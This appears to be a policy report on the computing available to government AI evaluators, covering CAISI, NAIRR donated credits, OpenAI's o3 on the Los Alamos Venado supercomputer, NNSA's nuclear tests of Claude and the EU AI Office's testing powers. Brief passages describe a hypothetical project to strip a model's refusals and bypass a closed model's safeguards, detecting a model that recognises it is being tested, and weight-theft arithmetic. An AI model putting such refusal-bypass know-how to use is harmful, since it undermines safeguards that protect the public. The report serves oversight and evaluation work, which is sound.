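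The set-up cost alone is 10 to 18 times CAISI's funding for 2026, and under the proposed timetable construction would not begin for at least a year. Until then, the federation proposes that CAISI use classified computers at the Department of Energy's laboratories, and later keep them as a second source of computing power for less sensitive tests. Using the laboratories' computers seems the better first step for an agency of CAISI's size. The government already owns them, and a few trials would show whether developers are willing to put model weights on them before anyone pays for a new building.

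### Executive Order 14409 and the classified agencies

CAISI had begun to prepare for classified work before the White House gave other agencies a larger role. Its May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow testing in classified environments, according to NIST, and experts from across the government can take part. CAISI also renegotiated its earlier agreements, which had given it access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release but did not require anyone to publish the results.

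On 2 June President Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary. The agencies in charge must consult NIST but do not need its agreement.

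The order does not specify what hardware the agencies should use. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, notes that the scheme relies on existing funds and that the resources and roles for the benchmarking are unclear. The NSA might run models on its own computers, but the promised "access" could equally mean a connection to the developer's machines. Secret tests could also run on a commercial host, since Amazon and Microsoft both operate separate clouds for classified government work. The order may therefore have moved some tests to another agency while leaving them on the machines of a cloud provider tied to an AI developer.

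Classified tests are harder for outsiders to check. CAISI disclosed enough about its DeepSeek test for readers to question the choice of host and repeat the published benchmarks. Nobody outside the agencies can do either with a secret test. In late June the Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings. Budd (2026) asked them to let the centre keep working alongside the NSA and publish its research where possible. The following month CAISI published results for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so any such order did not cover everything.

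The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. It recommends using federally funded research centres outside the agencies, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and units of MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. Using them would cost far less than a new Level 5 building if their facilities have enough GPUs for frontier models, which the agencies would need to check first.

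CAISI's position within the government is also changing. Reuters, citing a report by The Information, wrote in October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to the two officials whom the commerce secretary had invited six months earlier to help manage the centre. A publicly owned computer would not protect the people who decide what to test and publish from political pressure.

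### Tests without machines in Congress

Two proposals that the Congressional Research Service described in July would expand testing. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require an evaluation of certain models before release, and the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 covers security testing of frontier models. The summaries of both cover duties and procedures but not computers for government evaluators. If a law required more tests without funding computers, CAISI would probably rent more of them.

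Another bill, the EPIC Act, would create a foundation through which companies and charities could support NIST's work, including CAISI's. IFP favours the bill and expects the foundation to pay for things such as fellowships and partnerships, while Congress continues to fund the centre's core work. Cloud time would be an obvious gift for Amazon, Google or Microsoft to offer, and CAISI would find it hard to refuse because its entire compute budget may be about $1 million. Congress could reduce the conflict of interest by barring the foundation from funding tests with money or credits from any company that has a stake in the models being tested.

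## The US National AI Research Resource and its donated cloud credits

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), led by the National Science Foundation (NSF), gives American researchers and teachers free access to processors, data and AI models. It combines public supercomputers with computing time donated by AI companies. It resembles Britain's AIRR, except that Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have contributed to it.

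### What the partners put in

In January 2021 Congress set up a task force to plan the resource. Its roadmap called for $2.6 billion over six years, according to *National AI Research Resource*, a web page by Stanford's AI institute, HAI. That plan needed approval from Congress. In January 2024 the National Science Foundation instead began a two-year pilot, which President Biden had ordered the previous October. Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024) put the pilot's budget at $140 million.

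Eleven federal agencies and 25 companies, non-profits and foundations joined the National AI Research Resource at the start. The agencies supplied scientific data and time on the Department of Energy's Summit supercomputer and NSF-funded university machines. The companies offered cloud time, specialised chips, software and access to their models.

The table shows the main gifts from frontier developers and companies tied to them. The amounts come from FedScoop's *National Science Foundation rolls out NAIRR pilot with industry, agency support*. Microsoft has published its own terms. The last column comes from *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, a set of slides by Dahan (2026), who helps run the programme's website.

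| Company | Gift at launch | Condition | Status in January 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $20 million in Azure credits, plus access to models | For large GPU clusters, preference for projects that can start at once and keep the chips fully busy | Available | FedScoop; Microsoft; Dahan |
| Nvidia | $30 million in support, of which $24 million was computing on its DGX cloud | None reported | Cloud on pause | FedScoop; Dahan |
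| OpenAI | Up to $1 million in model credits | Research on AI safety, evaluations and effects on society | Available | FedScoop; Dahan |
| OpenAI | Up to $250,000 in model access and ChatGPT accounts | Historically Black colleges and other institutions that serve minorities | Not listed separately | FedScoop |
| Anthropic | Access to Claude for 10 researchers | Projects on climate change | Available | FedScoop; Dahan |
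| Amazon and Google | Cloud computing, amounts not reported | None reported | On pause | Dahan |

Anthropic's original gift was no use to anyone who wanted to test Claude for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's $1 million gift was meant for such work but would not pay for many large tests. AISI's bigger hacking test can use up to 17.8 billion tokens per model. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) includes a worked example in which text read by OpenAI's GPT-4o costs $5 per million tokens. At that price, a test using all 17.8 billion tokens would cost $89,000, and OpenAI's gift would cover 11 such tests. The gift could pay for about 60 smaller projects like the one in the example, which requests $16,000 of tokens for a year.

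The Amazon, Google and Nvidia clouds were already paused in September 2025, according to the same slides. Neither set of slides includes a reason. *NAIRR Program*, a page by the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility at a participating national laboratory, warned applicants that some resources might become unavailable once projects had used up what the donors had committed. That is the most likely explanation for the pauses, and it involves no hostility from the companies. But the pauses left Microsoft as the only one of the three big cloud providers aligned with AI developers that was still offering computing time through NAIRR.

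### How a safety project gets its computing time

Suppose a university team wants to find out how easily an attacker can train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The team plans to retrain an open-weight model and then try to bypass the refusals of one of OpenAI's closed models.

The team leader submits a proposal of up to three pages covering the scientific goal, the computing and any technical help needed, and the team's experience. Reviewers expect the proposal to show how the team calculated its computing needs. One application that Michael and Middelkoop cite as excellent asks for 50,000 GPU-hours, along with time on Intel's AI chips, and breaks this down over 200 training runs. According to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the programme supplies computing but doesn't pay salaries, so the team needs its own research funding.

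At least two reviewers judge whether the project is feasible, ready to start and relevant to the programme's priorities. A matching committee then assigns each successful project to a machine or service, and may change the amount or supplier the team requested. The team hears within three months and gets access one to three weeks later. It has a year to finish and must make its results public. Teams that want a trial of up to three months on a single resource can submit a shorter application and get an answer within two weeks.

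In this example, the retraining might run on Vista, a machine at the Texas Advanced Computing Center with 608 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips. The tests of the closed model would, as usual, send every prompt to machines OpenAI chose.

OpenAI might also learn of the project before it began. According to Dahan, the matching committee includes a representative of every resource provider. Applicants who want only government-funded resources can ask to have their proposals hidden from the other partners. A team that wants OpenAI's credits does not have that option, so companies could see its plan for attacking OpenAI's model. The rules allow several proposals at once, so the team could limit this exposure by submitting a separate proposal for the public machine and asking to have it hidden.

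The slides do not explain whether a company's representative can reject a project. *Building a National AI Research Resource* (Ho, King and colleagues, 2021), a Stanford blueprint for the programme, advised against letting anyone with a conflict of interest involving a supplier review applications. The pilot follows this advice only if the merit reviewers have no such conflicts. Even then, the companies take part in the next stage, when the committee decides what each project will get. NSF could reduce the problem by letting safety researchers spend OpenAI's credits without telling OpenAI what each project is for.

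Under a scheme called Deep Partnerships, some companies work more closely with selected research teams. The topics, deadlines and expectations vary by company. This could give a safety researcher help from engineers who know the model well, but it also gives the company more influence over the research than donating credits alone would.

The programme has supported at least one project relevant to testing models. A team from the University of Southern California and Germany's Max Planck Institute used the programme to build Hubble, a tool for studying how models memorise their training data, which can include test questions. The programme's announcement in a May 2026 copy of the NAIRR Pilot's *Current Opportunities* does not name the machine the team used.

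### From pilot to permanent programme

The pilot was due to end in January 2026, and NSF is now making it permanent, according to Government Executive (2026). On 1 September the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that it had won $35 million over five years to set up and run an operations centre with its Texas counterpart. The new centre will build a single website for all the resources, coordinate the suppliers and train users. About 900 research teams and educators used the pilot in its first two and a half years, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026).

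According to a summary of the call for bids, GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, the $35 million covers operations and coordination but not research or new infrastructure, so it buys no processors. It comes to $7 million a year, compared with an average of $433 million a year in the task force's plan.

Other programmes may add public hardware. In August 2026 NSF announced $100 million for regional computing hubs, starting with ten (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*). An equal split would give each hub $10 million, enough for about 300 chips at the price given by Isambard-AI's director, if the hub spent nothing on buildings or staff. The Texas centre also leads a much larger NSF computing facility, which the centre's director, Dan Stanzione, expects to serve NAIRR users who need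 large-scale computing.

In September, NSF said the programme had over 25 private-sector partners. The May copy of the programme's website lists 14 federal agencies and 25 outside partners, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Google, a founding partner, is no longer on the list.

Congress has still not established NAIRR in law, so the programme depends on NSF's budget and priorities. It has support from both parties. FedScoop reported that President Trump's AI Action Plan recommended building a "lean and sustainable" operation for NAIRR, while the administration was cancelling hundreds of other NSF grants. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29–0 for the CREATE AI Act, which would establish the programme in law. LegiScan's *US HB2385*, which tracks the bill, showed no further step by early September.

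A separate draft bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would give both NAIRR and CAISI a legal basis. According to Roll Call (2026), it would also override many state AI laws, which ties the computing programme to a much more divisive issue.

### How much of the computing is public

NSF did not say in its launch or operations-centre announcements what share of the resource is publicly funded, and the available figures conflict. UIDP, an association that promotes cooperation between universities and companies, reported in about 2025 that NSF had invested $30 million and that companies were contributing another $80 million a year in kind. If both figures are annual, companies supplied nearly three-quarters of the total. But the value of the donations depends on the prices companies set for their own services, and NSF's figure may leave out supercomputers it had already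 paid for.

A count of chips makes the public side look stronger. In January 2026 the programme listed five government-funded machines with Nvidia chips of the H100 generation: 608 chips in Texas, 456 in Illinois, 136 in San Diego, and 80 each in Pittsburgh and at Purdue University. That makes 1,360, a quarter of the number in Isambard-AI. If they ran without a break, they would deliver

1,360 chips × 24 hours × 365 days ≈ 11.9 million GPU-hours a year.

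Microsoft's $20 million in Azure credits would buy 5 million GPU-hours at an illustrative price of $4 each, or 2.5 million a year if researchers spent the credits over two years. The public machines would supply more than Azure if NAIRR received over a fifth of their computing time. NAIRR's actual share is unclear because NSF also allocates some of these machines through an older programme called ACCESS.

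With most of the large donated clouds paused, public machines may well provide most of the processor time now. Any of the five machines is large enough to run an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. For access to the leading closed models, though, researchers still depend on what OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft choose to offer.

### Whether CAISI can use it

CAISI seems to be eligible for the NAIRR Pilot. The pilot's published rules allow federal agencies to take part, though individual suppliers can set narrower rules. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, is a partner in the programme. Testing is also within the programme's scope, since Dahan gives "benchmarking existing models for capabilities, security, and trust" as an example of suitable work.

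There is no sign that CAISI has used the National AI Research Resource for its published tests. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on H200 and B200 chips, and none of the government-funded machines on the January list had either chip. It described the servers for its GLM-5.2 test as its own, which suggests they did not come from a research award. The programme publishes the name, subject and computing allocation of every project it accepts, so an award to CAISI should be easy to find.

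The rules also suit CAISI poorly. A three-month wait is too long for a test that must finish before a model's release, and even the two-week route could use up most of the available time. Publishing a summary of each project could alert a developer. Privacy and security protections differ by supplier, so CAISI would have to check each machine before putting secret questions on it.

NAIRR could still help CAISI with work that is neither urgent nor secret, such as developing new tests on open-weight models. An award of 50,000 GPU-hours would add about a fifth to the GPU time that CAISI's small computing budget might buy in a year. For now, the programme mainly serves outside researchers, and CAISI can adopt their methods once they are published.

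The Senate version of the *CREATE AI Act* (2026) would make CAISI's position clearer by admitting employees of federal agencies who can show a "mission-need". Some users might have to pay, but there would be a free tier. The bill requires NSF to set up a process for accepting gifts in kind and does not limit the conditions that donors may attach. It also does not bar a company from supplying the computing power for a test of its own model.

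Testbeds proposed in a draft law might suit an evaluator better than a general research programme, because their access rules could be designed for urgent and confidential work. The draft law, described in Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026), would create the testbeds to find security weaknesses in AI systems, including the ability to carry out cyberattacks without human help. The heads of NSF, NIST and the Energy Department would coordinate them.

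### Do the gifts extend the companies' hold?

Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, criticised NAIRR soon after its launch. She told Marketplace that the full programme would pay licence fees to cloud companies. The largest of these are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so public money meant to open up AI research would go to the firms that already dominate it. Nvidia, the main supplier of chips, would also benefit. She also objected that companies offered their models with "strings attached", because they decided which researchers or topics qualified.

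NAIRR's supporters point first to how little computing most academics have. Academics with any access typically have between one and eight GPUs, while industry researchers may have thousands, according to Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024). Princeton University announced it would buy 300 H100 chips in the same week that Meta announced it would buy 350,000. A donated cloud account may determine whether a researcher with one GPU can run a given experiment.

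Supporters also saw the gifts as a way to win public investment. At the launch, NSF's *Democratizing the future of AI R&D* called the pilot a "proof of concept" that would "ignite the level of investment needed" for the full programme.

Myers West's prediction about public money has not come true so far, mainly because the $2.6 billion never arrived. The cloud companies donated computing time in the pilot, and the new operations money goes to two universities. She was more accurate about Nvidia, which made all 1,360 of the newest chips in the public machines. Public ownership would not have avoided this, because a government-owned system would also have to buy its hardware from a few dominant suppliers, as Ho and colleagues acknowledged in 2021.

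She was right about the conditions, although they do not always favour the donor. OpenAI reserved its largest gift for research on safety and evaluations, which could produce results that embarrass the company. The greater risk is that a company can decline to renew its gift, as Amazon could with its credits for AISI's Alignment Project.

The supporters have a good case on access, since hundreds of projects received computing time that many could probably not have paid for. They also hoped for large public investment. The pilot helped to secure a permanent office, but nothing close to the hardware that the task force wanted. Providing more GPU-hours does not answer the objection from Myers West, who doubts that wider access is the right goal and would rather start with the problems society wants to solve, then ask whether AI can help.

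### Stanford's 2021 comparison of owning and renting

Before the pilot began, Ho and colleagues examined whether the government should rent cloud computing for the National AI Research Resource or build its own. They compared the five-year cost of Summit, a government supercomputer with 27,648 Nvidia V100 chips, with the cost of renting the same number of V100s from Amazon's cloud. They also collected earlier cost studies, mostly by universities. The table shows how many times more the cloud cost in each case.

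| System | Cost of owning | Cost of renting | Renting ÷ owning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit, in constant use | $192 million | About $1.44 billion | 7.5 |
| Summit, with use rising and falling each day | $192 million | About $540 million | 2.8 |
| Purdue University's cluster | Not given | Not given | 2.7 (Amazon), 3.2 (Microsoft), 5.5 (Google) |
| Indiana University's Big Red II | $10.1 million | $24.9 million | 2.5 |
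| Virginia Tech's clusters | $15.5 million | $136.3 million | 8.8 |
| Compute Canada, 2016 | Not given | Not given | 4 to 10 |

For Summit, Ho and colleagues assumed a 10% discount from Amazon, the same discount one large university had negotiated. The government would have needed an 88% discount for renting to cost as little as owning if use were constant. The less busy scenario assumed that demand peaked for 8.4 hours a day, five days a week, and could fall to zero at other times.

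The $192 million covers construction, engineering, maintenance and interest. It does not include electricity or most of the staff, and Ho and colleagues warned that it might miss such costs. They also noted that the laboratory that houses Summit asked for $225 million in 2021 to operate all its systems. If a third of that was for Summit, five years of operation would add $375 million, for a total of $567 million. Renting would then cost 2.5 times as much as owning under constant use, much less than the headline ratio suggests, and slightly less than owning when demand rose and fell.

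Stanford's institute received money and cloud credits from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the university had lobbied for the law that created the task force. The cloud donors had little to gain from a finding that renting cost far more than building, so their support is unlikely to explain it. Because a new machine would take about two years to build, Ho and colleagues recommended starting with rented computing and testing a public system alongside it. The pilot roughly followed this plan, but donations replaced much of the renting.

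The ratios are too old to guide a purchase because V100s are several generations behind and cloud prices and discounts have changed. In a more recent comparison that includes running costs, renting at an illustrative £2.50 per GPU-hour would cost 1.4 to 2 times as much as Isambard-AI at 70% to 100% use.

AWS argues on its blog for public-sector customers that GPU servers may need replacing every two to three years, which would raise the cost of owning them. AWS has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and Summit, completed in 2018, was still useful enough in 2024 for the government to contribute it to NAIRR. However, an evaluator has more reason than most researchers to want new chips, because it has to run the latest open-weight models, which are often very large.

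The blueprint treated computing power and government data as the main things academic researchers lacked. Access to frontier models is at least as scarce for anyone testing them in 2026.

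## OpenAI's models on the Los Alamos supercomputer Venado

A government can run a closed model on its own machine if the developer agrees to install the weights there. OpenAI agreed to this in 2025 and installed its reasoning model o3 on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Los Alamos acquired o3 for scientific and national-security research rather than to test the model, but a government evaluator could ask for the same arrangement.

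### What OpenAI installed

Los Alamos belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. A contractor, Triad National Security, manages the laboratory. HPE built Venado, which has 2,560 Nvidia GH200 chips. Britain's Isambard-AI, also built by HPE, has more than twice as many of the same chips, so something other than a lack of processors stops Britain from hosting a model like o3.

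Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on 30 January that it would install OpenAI's latest "o-series" models, which reason through a problem in text before they answer. It planned to move Venado to a classified network and share it with the other two nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia.

An OpenAI representative, accompanied by armed security, brought OpenAI's model weights to the laboratory in locked metal briefcases in May, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported on 28 August that Venado had moved to the classified network earlier in the year and was running o3, while Vox dates the move to August. The laboratory's computers are not connected to the wider internet.

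The weights are therefore stored on a machine that the government owns and a contractor runs. The announcements do not specify who may copy the weights, who holds any encryption keys or whether OpenAI's staff help run the model. OpenAI presumably licensed o3 to the laboratory and kept ownership of the model.

Microsoft's role is also unclear. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) mentions working with Microsoft on the installation, and Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported that the two companies would deploy the model together. Neither of the laboratory's announcements mentions Microsoft. Microsoft's cloud had exclusive rights to OpenAI's API at the time, so OpenAI may have needed Microsoft's consent, or Microsoft's engineers may have helped adapt the model. Nothing suggests that Microsoft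 can now see what runs on Venado.

Los Alamos says its classified research includes the ageing of plutonium and protection against biological threats. Scientists use o3 from their desktop computers much as other people use ChatGPT. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at the laboratory, told Vox he was surprised how fast people came to depend on it.

The move to the classified network cut off several unclassified research projects. Two more supercomputers, Mission and Vision, should restore some of the lost capacity. Vox expected them in summer 2026, but NNSA (2026) said in July that full deployment would come in 2027 and 2028. HPE will build both with Nvidia chips.

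In December 2025, OpenAI and the Energy Department signed a memorandum on further cooperation that leaves specific projects to later agreements. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes the models on Venado as a shared resource for the three laboratories but does not mention a successor to o3. In April 2026, Vox still named o3 as the installed model.

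### How the nuclear agency tested Claude

NNSA has also tested a closed model for dangerous abilities, though apparently not on its own supercomputers. In April 2024 its specialists began trying to get Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to reveal information that could help build a nuclear weapon. They later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot due to run until February 2025. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Claude ran in a top secret environment, and Anthropic used its partnership with AWS to prepare the model for government use.

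The Axios report doesn't identify the owner of the processors, but Amazon's classified cloud is the most likely host. If so, NNSA put some of its most sensitive questions to Claude on machines owned by one of Anthropic's largest investors. The classified setting may have kept Anthropic from seeing those questions, but Amazon would still have run the hardware. Venado was not a practical alternative in 2024 because it was not yet on a classified network.

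Anthropic did not disclose the findings. After a year of testing, NNSA gave the company a list of warning signs that NNSA could share without revealing secrets. As a safeguard, Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a separate AI system that sorts conversations about nuclear topics into harmful and harmless. Anthropic then wrote hundreds of artificial prompts, and NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly. It caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

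Those figures reveal the mix of prompts in the test. With no false alarms, every error was a missed harmful prompt, so

share of harmful prompts = 3.8% ÷ 5.2% ≈ 73%.

Only about a quarter of the prompts could have produced a false alarm. Almost all real conversations are harmless, so even a low rate of false alarms would matter, and a test of this size could easily miss it. The classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East when Anthropic began using it on real traffic.

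Los Alamos National Laboratory and OpenAI have also worked together on safety tests, separately from the Venado installation. The laboratory announced a study of how much GPT-4o helped experts carry out and correct harmless biology experiments that stood in for dangerous ones. This kind of study measures what people can do with a model's answers, so the researchers need to chat with the model but don't need its weights.

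| Work | Closed model | Purpose | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venado installation | OpenAI's o3 | Science and national-security research | Government supercomputer |
| NNSA's nuclear tests | Claude 3 Sonnet and 3.5 Sonnet | Testing for help with nuclear weapons | Not stated; probably Amazon's classified cloud |
| Los Alamos biology study | GPT-4o | Testing for help with laboratory work | Not stated; probably machines OpenAI chose |

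NNSA still uses Amazon for secret work. In June 2026 it opened a cloud environment, set up with AWS, for information that includes nuclear weapons secrets. It plans to run its first projects there for the Genesis Mission, a government programme that applies AI to science (NNSA, 2026). Although NNSA owns some of the country's most powerful computers, a commercial cloud can be more convenient for connecting its many sites.

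### What an evaluator would gain

The main benefit of a machine like Venado would be privacy. Prompts and command output normally go to the developer, but on a disconnected government machine they could stay with the evaluator, along with the scoring rules.

OpenAI kept some oversight of how the laboratories use its models, which could weaken that privacy. For nuclear security work, it promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice from its researchers with security clearances. If an evaluator accepted similar terms, the developer's staff might learn what it was testing. The evaluator's contract could instead let the developer approve broad types of test without seeing the questions.

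OpenAI also cannot disable o3 on Venado by closing an online account, whereas parts of the NSA lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). But a licence can expire, and a developer can stop fixing faults in the software that runs the model. The government can also stop the work. In February 2026 President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) noted that Claude was available throughout Lawrence Livermore. Such an order could also apply to a copy on a government machine.

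A stored copy would let an evaluator repeat a test a year later on exactly the same model. AISI could have used one in its sabotage study, when the early version of Claude Opus 4.5 was unavailable for one of the comparisons. The evaluator would have to check that its copy matched the model on sale to the public. The developer can supply a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the weights that changes if the weights change. This would confirm that the file arrived intact, but it wouldn't show which file the developer's public service was using. To check that, the evaluator could ask both models the same questions, using ones that don't need to stay secret, and look for differences.

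Local hosting would also remove the developer's limits on use. AISI's larger hacking test can use up to 17.8 billion tokens per model. If 16 chips could run one copy of a model at 5,000 tokens a second, an illustrative speed, ten copies would finish the whole test in about four days on 6% of Venado.

Access to the model's internals is less certain. An evaluator with the weights could in principle study the model's calculations as it answers, for signs that it has recognised a test, or retrain it to remove its refusals. The published accounts of Venado describe only scientists putting questions to o3. A developer could supply software that accepts prompts and returns answers but hides the calculations, and could forbid retraining in the licence. An evaluator would need to negotiate the rights to inspect and retrain the model before the weights arrived.

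### What the copy would lack

A model copied onto a disconnected machine does not update automatically. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the same month that Los Alamos announced it was running o3. Scientists can do useful work with an older model, but to warn about new dangers, an evaluator needs each new model before its release.

The first delivery to Los Alamos came about four months after the announcement, which is longer than the up to 30 days of early access to a model that Executive Order 14409 allows the US government. Later deliveries should be faster, because the contract, security approval and software would already exist. But developers may keep changing a model until shortly before release, so an evaluator might need it delivered several times.

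The weights also come without most of the safeguards that protect the public service. Anthropic's nuclear classifier, for example, is a separate system that monitors Claude's traffic. Another system reviews flagged conversations together, which helped Anthropic recognise that the ones about the Middle East were harmless. A developer could install the classifier alongside the weights, but an isolated machine would lack the traffic from ordinary users that this kind of monitoring uses, as well as the staff who investigate suspicious accounts.

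The missing safeguards are an advantage when testing what a model can do. But an evaluator that wants to know how easily a criminal could misuse the finished product still has to test the developer's online service. It could ask its most secret questions on the government machine and attack the safeguards through the online service.

### What would persuade a developer

Developers have two main reasons to refuse a request for their weights: theft and the loss of trade secrets. The files are small enough to steal easily. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. The time needed to copy it over a network depends on the speed of the connection:

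at 1 gigabit a second: 8 trillion bits ÷ 1 billion ≈ 2.2 hours
at 1 megabit a second: 8 trillion bits ÷ 1 million ≈ 93 days.

A host could therefore greatly slow the theft of a model's weights by limiting how fast data can leave the machine. Text takes up so little space that even the slower connection could carry roughly 30,000 tokens a second, enough for most tests. Cutting the connection, as Los Alamos does, gives stronger protection against outsiders but does not stop an employee with a portable drive. To guard against insiders, a host could encrypt the stored weights, ban removable drives and require two people to approve any access to the files. A developer would probably also want proof that the host had deleted the weights when the licence ended, and the right to inspect the access records.

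The weights also reveal a model's size and structure, and the accompanying software may show how the developer runs it cheaply. A government laboratory is unlikely to sell a competing chatbot, but its employees and contractors can move to rival companies. An evaluator that held several developers' models would be a more attractive target for thieves, and each developer would want its weights kept apart from the others. Hardware that hides the weights from the host could reduce how much a developer has to trust the host.

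Los Alamos could meet many of these conditions with protections it already had for nuclear weapons data, including closed networks and staff with security clearances. Isambard-AI handles only OFFICIAL data, so Britain would probably need a separate machine or a secured part of a new one. An American developer might also need US government permission to send the weights abroad.

Even with good security, a developer could still refuse. OpenAI had commercial and political reasons to work with the laboratories, which by OpenAI's count employ about 15,000 scientists. Axios reported that OpenAI presented the deal as part of its effort to work with the Trump administration. An evaluator has far fewer users to offer and may publish results that embarrass the developer.

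A government could give its evaluator more bargaining power by making testing a condition of its purchases. A department that buys a closed model for its scientists could require in the contract that the developer let a government evaluator test the installed copy and deliver each new version early enough to be tested before release. A developer that refused would risk losing the sale.

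## The European AI Office: legal powers to test and a network of public supercomputers

The European Union's AI Office can demand access from AI developers without their agreement. The Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, a law passed in 2024. British and American evaluators, by contrast, test closed models under voluntary agreements. Los Alamos could run o3 on its own machine because OpenAI agreed to deliver the weights.

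### What Article 92 allows

The AI Office may test a model in two situations, according to the current legal text on the European Commission's *Article 92* page. It can check whether a developer is meeting its legal duties when the documents it has obtained are not enough to tell. It can also investigate a systemic risk, a danger large enough to affect the EU as a whole, particularly after its panel of independent scientists raises an alert. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

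The Commission may then request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. It must give its reasons and a deadline, and it can appoint outside experts to do the testing.

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Since 3% exceeds €15 million once turnover passes €500 million, the largest developers risk far more than €15 million if they refuse.

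### What a developer may have to open up

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for a model's weights, its source code and access to the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission can also ask to inspect and change the system's internal state during a test, and to have every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. AISI could not read GPT-5's full reasoning in its sabotage study, but the Commission could demand that kind of access if an evaluation needed it.

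The Commission can set a minimum speed too, so a developer's usage limit need not slow a large test. To finish AISI's larger hacking test, at up to 17.8 billion tokens, in five days, the Commission would need

17.8 billion ÷ (5 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 41,000 tokens a second.

It could write that figure into its decision, and the developer would have to find the capacity.

To keep a developer from learning the test questions, the Commission may also require it to switch off any logging of the Commission's tests, as far as this is necessary to keep them confidential. The duty falls on the developer, not its cloud company, so if Claude were running in Amazon's cloud, Anthropic would presumably have to get Amazon to stop its own logging. The Commission would still need a way to confirm that nothing had recorded the prompts. Some safeguards against misuse depend on logs, so the Commission might have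 to test those separately with the logging on.

The regulation does not specify where a test must run. Access to the weights could mean working with them on the developer's premises or receiving a copy on a European supercomputer. Because the access has to be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation, a developer could argue that it does not need to send a copy. That argument would be strong for a test that only puts questions to the model, but weaker if the questions were too sensitive to send to the developer.

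The regulation also does not settle who pays. The developer must provide access, which suggests that it pays for its own staff and machines, but no clause addresses whether it may charge for tokens. The Commission could probably afford the tokens even for a test as large as AISI's. Running the weights on a European machine would shift the cost of the GPUs to the Commission or the machine's owners.

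### Requests for documents, and no known test

So far the Office seems to have used its power to demand information but not its power to test. It sent developers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. It also covered an open letter urging the EU to follow these requests with evaluations and to build the capacity to verify developers' claims. The signatories pointed out that the law's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

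The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gained access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 three months after selected partners did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). ENISA is separate from the AI Office, and Article 92 gives it no power of its own to demand access to a model.

*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* (Martino Lena, 2026) notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside developers' offices. These teams would see new models early, but unless they brought their own equipment, their scoring rules and results would also sit on the developer's machines. Martino Lena supports access but considers it only a first step, because developers still largely decide what counts as safe and when they have tested enough. Giving the teams a supercomputer would not change who makes those decisions either.

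### Who tests for the Office, and on whose computers

The AI Office has hired outside organisations to build many of its tests. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a tender notice with the same main title as the law, divides the work into six contracts. Five cover specific dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over AI; harmful manipulation; and wider harm to society. Under these five, contractors are to develop new evaluation tools that stay private to the Commission, so it matters who can access the computers that store them.

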